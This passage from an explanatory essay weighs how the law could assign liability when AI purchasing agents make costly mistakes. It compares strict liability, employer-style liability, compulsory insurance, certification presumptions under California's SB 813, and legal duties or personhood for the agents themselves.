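Current law probably leaves the packaging loss with the owner, even if the company could have prevented it more cheaply. *Strict liability* would make the company pay for certain harms whether or not it was careless. In the earlier example, an agent made ten million purchases a month and signed about 1,000 bad contracts. If each costs $1,400, the monthly loss is $1.4 million, or 14 cents per purchase. A company that had to pay this would want any fix that cost less than 14 cents per purchase, and it could spread the remaining losses across all its users. Users also wouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside software they can't inspect.

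Under strict liability, owners would have less reason to mention renewals, and some would blame the agent for contracts they had wanted at the time and later regretted. Courts could reduce awards to careless users, but they would then have to judge carelessness, which strict liability was supposed to avoid. The case for strict liability seems stronger when agents harm outsiders such as Hugging Face, who never chose to use them.

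Lawmakers could treat AI agents like employees and make whoever uses them pay for their wrongs. Businesses then couldn't reduce their liability by replacing staff with software, and victims would know whom to claim from. But a shop owner can't train an AI agent or judge its skills the way they could with an employee, and one serious mistake could bankrupt a small shop.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) also places final responsibility on owners and users. The argument comes from Promise Theory, which models a system as independent parts that can make promises only about their own behavior. Whoever receives a service can refuse it, so responsibility moves down the chain to the people who use the result. But people can be free to refuse a service without being able to judge it. The shop owner is at the end of the chain and knows the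 least about how the agent works.

Compulsory insurance would help when the liable person can't afford to pay. In the example, an insurer would need to collect 14 cents per purchase plus its own costs. But it would have to estimate the risk from past losses, and developers may replace the model before many losses have accumulated. Agents that share a model can also fail together, while car insurers can usually expect their customers' crashes to be spread out over time. If a faulty update raised the agents' error rate to one in 100 for a month, the losses would jump from $1.4 million to $140 million.

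Another approach would reduce companies' liability in return for outside checks. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed a presumption against liability for AI certified by an approved private organization, though claimants could try to rebut it. The presumption would reward companies for submitting to inspection and make their costs more predictable, but it would also make cases harder for victims, who already have trouble proving what went wrong. A certificate may also reveal little about how an agent behaves after an update.

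The most radical proposals place duties on the AI itself. Burgess imagines people treating agents first as artifacts, then as minors, and only later as responsible individuals. A legal duty could be useful even if nobody can punish an agent for breaking it. For example, courts could ask whether an agent buying packaging took as much care as a competent human buyer would, without first having to find a careless person.

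A duty to pay compensation is more problematic, because somebody would have to give the agent money. A company could put a few thousand dollars in its agent's account and leave victims to claim against that. The committee's analysis quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who similarly warns that granting AI legal personhood could let the companies that profited from an AI avoid liability for the harm it does. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping the company and the owner liable for whatever the agent's account doesn't cover.
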